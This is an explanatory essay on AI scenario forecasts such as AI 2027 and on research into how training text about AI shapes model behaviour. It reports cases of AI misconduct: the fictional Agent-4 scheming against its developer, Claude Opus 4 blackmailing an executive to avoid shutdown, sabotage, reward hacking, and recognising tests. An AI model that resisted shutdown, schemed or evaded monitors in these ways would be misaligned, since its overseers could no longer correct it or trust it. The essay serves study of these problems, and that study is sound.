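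The researchers and their colleagues then created the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors pictures of two possible accidents and asked them to choose one. The pictures varied several features at once, such as the number of victims and their ages, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. The site collected over 40 million decisions from around the world, and these differed between cultures. Because visitors chose to take part, they did not represent their countries. They also knew exactly who would die, which would be uncertain before a real accident.

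Rahwan and colleagues identify three general threats to such experiments. Participants may be wrong about how they would behave. The real technology may differ from the one in the experiment, as happened when researchers asked people about using nanotechnology to improve their minds. And society may change in the meantime, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

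The driverless-car surveys illustrate the second threat. They asked people whether they would buy such a car, but by 2024 Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco, and nobody could yet buy a fully autonomous vehicle. A passenger taking a ten-minute taxi ride may care less about the car's moral rules than a parent choosing a family car.

Researchers can reduce the first threat by making the simulation more realistic. In some studies, a hidden experimenter has controlled a robot "boss" while volunteers believed it was making its own decisions. A town could use the same method before buying a water AI. Engineers would sit at a simulated control desk and receive recommendations, a few of them dangerous, from a person pretending to be the AI. Half the engineers would have to write down a reason before approving each recommendation. If they caught more of the dangerous ones than the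 other half, the town would have some evidence for requiring written reasons.

Superintelligence is a much less suitable subject for these experiments. Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to choose technologies that exist at least as small prototypes and whose effects are moderate and appear quickly. They think experimenters should divide AI into narrower applications, because volunteers cannot realistically imagine how they would behave after a technology had changed almost everything around them.

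## Scenarios that present a forecast as a story

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story offered as a prediction or a plausible path. Forecasters can use one to describe, month by month, how they expect a superintelligence to arrive, and then compare the description with events. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published in April 2025. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

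### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The group's leader, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The AI Futures Project credits him with predicting that models would reason step by step in text, that governments would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips, and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. The group adds that he got many things wrong, but it does not list the mistakes alongside the successes, so readers cannot tell from the list how often he was right.

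In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland, a forecaster, described how they wrote the new scenario. He wrote a first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

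Lifland says the team based only part of the story on forecasts it had already made. It forecast computing power early and used the results directly in the story. For the AIs' goals, it listed several hypotheses and used the one it thought likeliest. But by the time the team finished forecasting when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, moving the plot by a year would have taken a great deal of work. Those forecasts affected the spacing of some milestones, but they mainly served to explain the reasoning behind dates already in the story.

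The title of *AI 2027* also misled people. According to its notes, 2027 was roughly the authors' mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the years by which they thought the chance reached 50%, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The mode can be much earlier than the median, as when a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and spreads the rest thinly over later decades.

### The plot and the predictions inside it

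In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. China steals one of them, Agent-2, in February 2027. Agent-3 automates coding in March. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to OpenBrain. Researchers notice warning signs, and somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

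The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues racing and has a superintelligence by December 2027. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, negotiate a peace treaty that serves only themselves. Robots and factories spread across the world, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to systems that reason in English so that people can follow what they are doing, as *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* describes. People narrowly stay in control. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown ending to show how things might go better.

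Parts of AI 2027 are forecasts that anyone can check. It predicts scores on a coding test, company revenues, and dates for four milestones: an AI that matches the best human coder (March 2027), one that matches the best humans at all AI research (August), one vastly better than any human AI researcher (November), and a superintelligence (December). Other parts are guesses that its authors considered unlikely. In the story, Agent-4 values knowledge, influence and its own survival for their own sake, and Lifland recalls giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

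*AI 2027* includes some scenes to hold the reader's attention, such as a troubled President wondering whether the AIs are on his side, and bioengineered creatures in 2035 that sit in offices and approve of everything the machines do. These scenes are not a sensible basis for grading the scenario.

Lifland gives a reason for including some strange events anyway. If every month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, the chance of at least one in two years is about 52%. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for each month would never include one, so the story would be too uneventful for the period as a whole.

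### Narrative technique and fan fiction

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, praises AI 2027 as a thriller but argues that it persuades through narrative technique rather than forecasting. He says it never explains how anyone builds the increasingly powerful agents, and instead changes the subject to politics. For example, readers learn about Agent-3 partly from a scene in which the President has seen it in a briefing, and they may infer that it is formidable because important people are worried.

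Marcus reads the prose perceptively, but he overstates the lack of a mechanism. He dismisses "neuralese recurrence" and "iterated distillation and amplification" as science-fiction mumbo jumbo, although the scenario explains both in separate boxes. In neuralese recurrence, a model passes its internal numbers back to itself instead of writing its thoughts down as text. The scenario cites a 2024 paper from Meta that tried this. In iterated distillation and amplification, developers let a model think for a long time, keep its best answers, and train a new model to produce them quickly. AlphaGo learned in a similar way. Both ideas are real, but the explanations don't show that they would produce a superhuman coder by March 2027.

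Marcus also multiplies probabilities. If the dark ending needs eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, its probability is about one in 26 billion. Harms's objection to such calculations applies here too, since an AI that had automated research would make several of the later conditions more likely. Marcus's argument is stronger when he compares the story to the case of Linda the bank teller, in which added detail makes a description seem more probable.

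His most serious complaint is about the stories' effects. He thinks tales of imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money and encourage American and Chinese hawks, and so speed up the race that the authors want to slow. Nobody has measured whether they do. The race ending warns against racing, since OpenBrain's leaders ask "Why stop when we are winning?" and everyone dies. But a reader who doubts that the AIs would betray humans could still come away believing that superintelligence is worth racing for.

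In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, the linguist Emily Bender (2025) calls the scenario *AI 2027* "disguised fan fiction". Fan fiction writers use a world somebody else invented, so they can leave out much of the background that fellow fans already know. In her view, *AI 2027* borrows its world from Bostrom and the rest of the TESCREAL movement, and makes sense only to people who already accept that world's logic. She does not mean that fan fiction is bad, but she objects to presenting the scenario as serious policy advice.

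Bender is right that the plot depends on earlier theory. Agent-4's goals come almost directly from the idea of instrumental convergence, and someone who rejects that idea will find its behaviour arbitrary. The word "disguised" is harder to defend. *AI 2027* calls itself a scenario on its opening page and marks several points where uncertainty grows. In the week after its release, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) told newspaper readers that it was "a detailed fictional scenario". Readers also don't need to know Bostrom's work to follow the scenario's predictions of revenue and test scores.

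### The model behind the dates

The most detailed criticism concerns the mathematics. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the code behind the forecast of a superhuman coder.

The forecast relies on METR's measurements of "time horizon". An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecast starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gives roughly 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and the third about 3.6.

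These intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. After t months the horizon is roughly 15 ÷ (1 − t/45)⁶·⁶ minutes, which grows without limit as t approaches 45.

| Time horizon | Doublings | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 18.4 | 22.5 |
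| 256 hours | 10 | 29.3 | 45 |
| About 130 working years | 20 | 39.5 | 90 |
| Infinite | No limit | 45 | Never |

The 45 months do not depend on the starting point. An AI that could at first handle only tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach any threshold, even tasks lasting a trillion years, by the same deadline. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the forecast's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecast therefore depends very little on how good today's AI is.

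titotal found other problems:

- The "exponential" alternative also grew faster than exponentially, because the authors added a speed-up from AI's help with research. Run backwards, the formula implied a much bigger speed-up since 2022 than the 3% to 30% that one of the forecasters had estimated.
- A second method fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the code never used the result. Each forecaster typed in a date instead.
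- The authors had publicised a graph of "AI 2027's prediction" that did not come from their model.

METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters. The curves fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several of these points in a reply under titotal's article. They apologised for the graph, removed one faulty argument and paid titotal $500. But they defended using judgement where data do not exist, and challenged critics to build something better. They justified the shrinking intervals by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Their revised model still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. A third party, in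 *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

The critique shows that the model could not independently confirm the 2027 guess, because the choice of curve largely determined the result, but it does not show that the guess was bad. This fits Lifland's own account, in which the model mainly served to explain dates the authors had already chosen. People who trusted the scenario because of its graphs were therefore relying on the authors' judgement.

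### What concreteness is for

Lifland and his co-authors defend their method mainly by arguing that vague forecasts are hard to learn from. Working out every step made them notice gaps. For instance, they tried to write an ending in which a long pause gave people time to solve alignment. According to AXRP, Lifland admitted that they could not make the necessary international politics realistic, a difficulty that an essay recommending a pause could have glossed over.

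A concrete story also lets critics say exactly where they disagree, and the authors offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Lifland was disappointed with the response. Some people wrote thoughtful criticism, but few wrote an alternative scenario of comparable quality, and many focused on the year in the title.

The strongest argument for making a scenario concrete is that events can prove it wrong. The authors describe a simple procedure: write a detailed trajectory, wait, check how fast the world is moving along it, and adjust the rest of the forecast to match.

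### The first results

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
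| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding result was worse than it looks because the best score was already 72% when the authors wrote. They expected a gain of 13 percentage points by the middle of the year, and the actual gain was 2.5. They also conceded that AI was helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research. Marcus had correctly doubted that agents would be "great" at such research by the end of 2025.

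The headline figure depends on how the authors combined their 15 predictions. Seven concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop those seven from dominating the result. The plain average of the individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%.

The faulty graph made a larger difference. METR's measured time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the published graph. Someone relying on the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule, when it was slightly ahead of the model run. The match only modestly supports the model titotal attacked, because many of the rival curves also lie close together for the first year.

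The story places the takeoff between January and December 2027. At 65% of the predicted speed, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reviewed the story more broadly a year after its publication and found "an unnerving number of parallels" with real events. Its author moved his forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. FutureSearch is not an independent reviewer, because it contributed to the original timeline forecast. In one close parallel, the story's Agent-1 becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to write code, and Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had acquired its hacking skills in much the same way.

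Another parallel is much looser. In the story, OpenBrain loses employees who sympathise with AI safety, while the government and the company grow closer. In reality, the Pentagon labelled all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its terms. FutureSearch sees similar political logic in the two cases. A story with hundreds of details will resemble many events if readers can decide afterwards what counts as a resemblance. FutureSearch did note that China had played little of the role the plot gives it.

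An independent reader reduced this freedom by listing 53 predictions and giving each a status. About a year after publication, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule and 10 were on track. Another 4 were behind, 13 were only beginning to emerge and 9 were not yet testable. If the first three groups count as successes, the success rate is 51% of all 53, 61% without the untestable predictions, and 87% without the emerging ones as well. Predictions about security and government were often ahead of schedule, while those about capabilities were behind.

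Kokotajlo and his co-authors kept changing their forecasts. During 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding slipped to late 2029. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated the later dates as an admission that people had been planning around a fantasy. In April 2026 the group moved its medians about a year and a half earlier, which put Kokotajlo's at mid-2028. Time horizons were doubling every four months instead of the 5.5 they had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project also lists a 16 August update, which added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up research.

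That speed-up may now be close to the one in the story, where AI nearly doubles the pace of software research by the end of 2026. Ajeya Cotra estimated that methods at Anthropic were improving two to three times as fast as before, which would match or exceed the story's pace, though she was measuring something slightly different and looked at only one company.

### What a good score says about the ending

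*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which everyone dies and one in which people keep control. They share every event until the committee's decision in late 2027, so grading the earlier predictions would give no reason to expect one ending over the other, even if all of them came true on the right day.

The early and late parts also rest on different kinds of reasoning. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. The later parts rely on guesses about how AI would speed up its own development, what goals it would acquire, and how a machine smarter than people would behave. The scenario compares this last guess to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A good record on revenue shows that the forecasters understand the industry, which is some reason to listen to them about 2027, but that record is very weak evidence about biological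 weapons in 2030.

Evidence can still bear on some of the intermediate steps. In the story, training rewards Agent-3 for looking honest, and the researchers cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. The finding that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader is relevant to that claim, whatever SWE-bench scores turn out to be. There is no comparable evidence yet on whether such a model would then plot against its developer for months without anyone stopping it. Lifland and Kokotajlo do not expect even the results for 2026 to settle whether a takeoff will begin in 2027.

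### An illustration and a plan

Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, spreads a disease, makes itself indispensable to the survivors and finally destroys humanity. They use the story to illustrate how people could lose, and do not expect events to follow it. They argue that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play.

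Sable's story is a reply to people who cannot imagine how a program without a body could kill anyone. One workable route is enough to answer them, even if it is unlikely. The story would fail if any step were impossible, or if it worked only because every human character acted foolishly. But a possible route does not show that disaster is likely, let alone nearly certain, so the book's main claim has to rest on its arguments about goals and control.

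In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, after a decade spent solving alignment and spreading power more widely. Society still changes greatly during the delay. An interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, reports that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

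The same event would count differently for each work:

| Event | *AI 2027*, a prediction | Sable, an illustration | Plan A, a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, and no superintelligence by 2036 | Much too early | Unaffected, since the book gives no date | Wrong about how urgent the treaty was |
| An AI takes over by a route nobody foresaw | Right about the danger, wrong about the path | Its general warning was right | Governments did not adopt it, or it failed |
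| A treaty in 2028 that holds until alignment is solved | Wrong about what governments would do | Still a possible route if they had acted otherwise | Success |
| A treaty in 2028 that one side secretly breaks | Wrong about the treaty | Unaffected | Failure at the point where it most needed to work |

Unlike a prediction, Plan A must therefore show that inspectors could detect cheating, that both governments would gain by keeping to the deal, and that people would want to live through the decade it describes. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, have already attacked the premise that superintelligence would be a disaster. In *AI 2040*, Tremlett (2026) opened a forum discussion of the plan, and the first commenter could not see whom such scenarios were for.

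The authors' experience suggests that the hardest part of Plan A is getting governments to agree to it. In 2025 they could not write a believable story in which governments paused for long enough, and Plan A asks for a ten-year pause. They may have found better ideas since, and governments sometimes agree to things that looked impossible shortly before. But Plan A gives no reason why Washington and Beijing would sign, and its detail cannot make up for that.

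## What AI models learn from stories about AI

Language models learn from text that includes novels, film plots and forecasts in which AI systems betray people. Some researchers worry that training on text in which AI systems behave badly makes real systems more likely to behave badly too. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named this problem "self-fulfilling misalignment". Writing as TurnTrout (2025) in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, he urged AI companies to test for the effect and act quickly if they found it.

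### How a story could change a model

A model predicts text better if it can infer what kind of speaker produced it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the word "persona" for the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. On this account, a model learns to imitate many personas, including those of characters called "AI". If many fictional computers fight back when people try to switch them off, the model will learn to predict that an AI fights back when someone tries to switch it off.

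When developers later train the model to be an assistant, they may be assembling the assistant from fragments of personas the model has already learned, in which case it could inherit values that nobody chose. This later training also cannot cover every situation. For example, an assistant that has mostly answered questions may come across an email saying that somebody plans to shut it down. Because this resembles the opening of a thriller, the model may continue it the way thrillers usually do.

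Models can act on descriptions of themselves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When told in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German.

Anthropic saw something similar in a commercial product while training Claude 4, when the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research. The persona came from a set of research transcripts, not a story. Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

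### Models trained on good and bad examples

In January 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues released *Alignment Pretraining*, the first controlled study of how text about AI affects the models trained on it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL. Two more learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in dangerous situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

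The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, based on Agent-4's plot in *AI 2027*, the model had to choose between giving its successor the developers' goals and giving it the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The invented documents covered the situations in the 2,671 main questions but not those in a second set of 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

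| Text about AI | Main questions | Second set | Main questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives results after the models had learned to act as assistants, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Good examples had a large effect that lasted through further training, but the evidence about bad examples is less clear. Random guessing would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so a score of 51% looks more like guessing than a preference for betrayal. The increase did not carry over to the second set of questions. After further training, the model that had seen extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier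 to train out of a model that is familiar with it.

Bad examples did much more harm when the researchers added them only in the last stage of the original training. The model then chose the misaligned action 74% of the time on the main questions and 68% on the second set. Further training lowered the rate on the main questions to 43%, still above the 34% for ordinary text.

None of these figures measures the effect of fiction alone, because the invented documents included research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film plots. A separate test used only fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give Huck a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than the mixed documents. Long stories are mostly plot and scenery, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from Huck's journey to a question about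 deceiving its developers. The mixed documents also resembled the test questions much more closely.

### The blackmail tests

The best-known case of an AI behaving like a fictional villain is an experiment with Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*). *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a version in which Claude monitors email at an invented company and discovers that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In some versions of the test, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive up to 96% of the time.

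*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of misbehaviour in Claude models for Anthropic. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This supports the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that a different name brought back expectations about AI from before that training. But the model misbehaved fairly often under its own name too.

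The researchers then tried to change those older expectations. They generated stories about AI characters who follow Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail, but a model trained on them did better in the tests. Training on a larger set of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

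The documents account for part of that fall. When the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the documents they were already using, blackmail and similar misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In many of these stories, a narrator described how the AI set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm in ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether this psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

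### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

Anthropic said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil", according to Euronews (2026). The Next Web reported this under a headline saying that Claude had learned to blackmail from stories. The technical report says more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but it describes no experiment in which researchers removed the science fiction and checked whether the blackmail stopped.

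Good stories reduce blackmail, but they could do so even if bad stories did not cause it. Tice and colleagues came closer to testing the cause when they removed most text about AI and misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. This suggests that such text contributes to the problem. But they removed news and research along with fiction, and the model still chose the misaligned action almost a third of the time.

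Anthropic also blames gaps in its own safety training. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all of that training used conversations in which the model had no tools, but in the blackmail test the model could read and send email. Kutasov and colleagues later added descriptions of tools to some safety exercises. Although the tools were useless for the tasks, the model then improved faster on the blackmail test and others like it. So even if the model got the idea of blackmail from science fiction, better safety training might have stopped it from acting on that idea.

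Instrumental convergence is a rival explanation that doesn't depend on fiction. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that it gives real AIs the same reason to resist being switched off as fictional ones. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce typical reasoning from a model that chose blackmail, which was that its goal was to serve American interests, a shutdown would stop it from doing so, and it should therefore use the affair to prevent the shutdown. This is very close to Bostrom's argument. The model might have worked it out, or it might have picked it up from Bostrom, from novels or from stories about people trying to stay alive. In the comments on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, one reader argued from earlier evidence that a model "understands self-preservation even without the fictional examples".

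### Stories compared with explained reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations instead of stories. Without this training, the model misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three tests that gave it chances to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

- Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.
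- Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.
- Nearly tripling the amount of text with reasons reduced it to about 1%.
- A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked just as well.

The advice conversations are especially good evidence that the lesson generalised, because the AI in them never faced a temptation itself. Their quality mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

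Explained reasons reduced misbehaviour about sevenfold, from 22% to 3%, while the documents and stories reduced blackmail about threefold, from 65% to 19%. The comparison is rough because the tests and starting models differed. The stories also contained reasons, since their narrators described how the AI characters made decisions. Stories can therefore either explain good behaviour or only show it, and the clearest result is that explaining it works better.

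Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found further evidence for the value of explanation. Before the usual training in good behaviour, they trained models on documents discussing the rules and values the models should follow. Two models that then received identical training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen.

### Replications and objections in 2026

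In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

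On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to a model and so help it learn good behaviour later.

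This finding is a serious problem for the simple theory that models copy whatever AI characters do. It conflicts less directly with Anthropic's results, because OpenAI's documents described what AIs did in particular scenarios, while many of Anthropic's described Claude's character and values. Anthropic also followed the training on its documents with safety training.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training overrides the effect of such documents in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of fair principles. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

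Changing 164 of the practice examples so that they favoured profit reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so anyone who only asked about its values would have missed the change. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not yet show that training on such documents can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful AI, though they add that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. Their result weakens the case for good stories, but it should also make bad stories less frightening, because if 164 examples can override a large body of text about fairness, a few well-chosen examples might also override text about treachery.

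Two results on a related problem also conflict. A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that researchers had eliminated this wider misbehaviour with documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar attempt, in which about 56,000 documents presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

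AI models can also learn behavior from stories about people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, somebody insulted the adviser, who then gave subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

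The same researchers found that models copied most from characters who resembled them. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The model picked up the habit of talking about bees. If the finding applies to AI characters, HAL, who is courteous and competent until the crew threaten to disconnect him, would be a worse influence than the Terminator. Stories about human professionals would also matter more than people debating science fiction's influence assume.

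The blackmail test has become harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that none of the company's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. But *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which found no blackmail by four recent models from three companies, attributes their refusals to the scenario having been public for so long. Familiarity could explain some of the later perfect scores, but not the results of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, which used models whose original training predated the scenario's publication. Even after the scenario's publication, a specially trained version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B still chose blackmail in 11 of 60 runs in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), and in 23 of 60 when its instructions put results above ethics.

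### Whether people should stop writing about dangerous AI

If text about treacherous AI makes models treacherous, people who warn about superintelligence may be helping to create the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, raised this point in the first reply to Turner's essay. He agreed with the essay but asked Turner to add that people should still discuss openly how AI could go wrong, and that developers should change how AIs are trained rather than how people talk. He expected some critics to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who worries about AI. Turner at first called the request defensive writing, but he added a note telling pessimists not to stop sharing their opinions. He also doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens of training text.

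The experiments support him. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples, which raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. That is about 42,000 novels of 100,000 words, at roughly 130,000 tokens each. By contrast, the 100 harmful stories that changed GPT-4.1 contained no more words in total than one such novel. The two studies measured different things, but the size of the contrast suggests that how developers use a text matters far more than whether somebody writes it, so novelists have little reason to make their stories about dangerous AI end more happily for the sake of future models.

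Another of Turner's readers argued that silence would have been better only if text about misaligned AI were the sole cause of misalignment. If training on human writing is dangerous for other reasons too, people have to discuss the danger to avoid it. Once *2001: A Space Odyssey* existed, nobody could keep such stories out of the world's writing anyway.

Transformer describes three options for developers: remove stories about bad AIs, label them as bad, or add many stories about good ones. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. A model also needs training text about deception to help researchers detect it. Removal can also fail. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a model trained on invented records of an AI using tools. In a later test, the model leaked information in about 24% of cases, up from 4.6%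 before this training, and filtering the harmful actions out of the records made no meaningful difference.

Safety researchers have a better reason than novelists to keep some of their work out of training data. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argues that models should not learn about the security measures people use against them. A model that had to work out for itself how to evade those measures would be more likely to make a mistake and get caught. Tests also become less useful when models learn about them in training. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred that it was in a test less than 10% of the time, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. Redwood thinks this was probably because Sonnet 4.5 had encountered such tests in training.

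Some people have begun to produce stories for models. *AI 2027* suggests giving an AI a million stories about AIs that cooperate with humans, and one organisation received $5,000 to explore an "AI fiction publishing house". A group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments.

Cegłowski wanted better science fiction for programmers, but he might not like the stories that work best for training models. The evidence favours short, explicit stories in which an AI considers deceiving someone, explains why it should not, and tells the truth. Lem's Golem would be a poor example for a model to follow because it is disobedient.

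Critics who blame science fiction for AI misbehaviour support, perhaps without meaning to, the claim that current methods can produce unintended goals. If they are right, ordinary training text gave a model a harmful tendency that its developers did not want, and safety training failed to remove it. The finding that o3 increasingly favoured its grader supports the same claim.

The effect might also grow as models improve. Changing the AI's name was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4 behave worse. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a warning from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that the problem could become much worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because their training data appears to portray such systems far more negatively.
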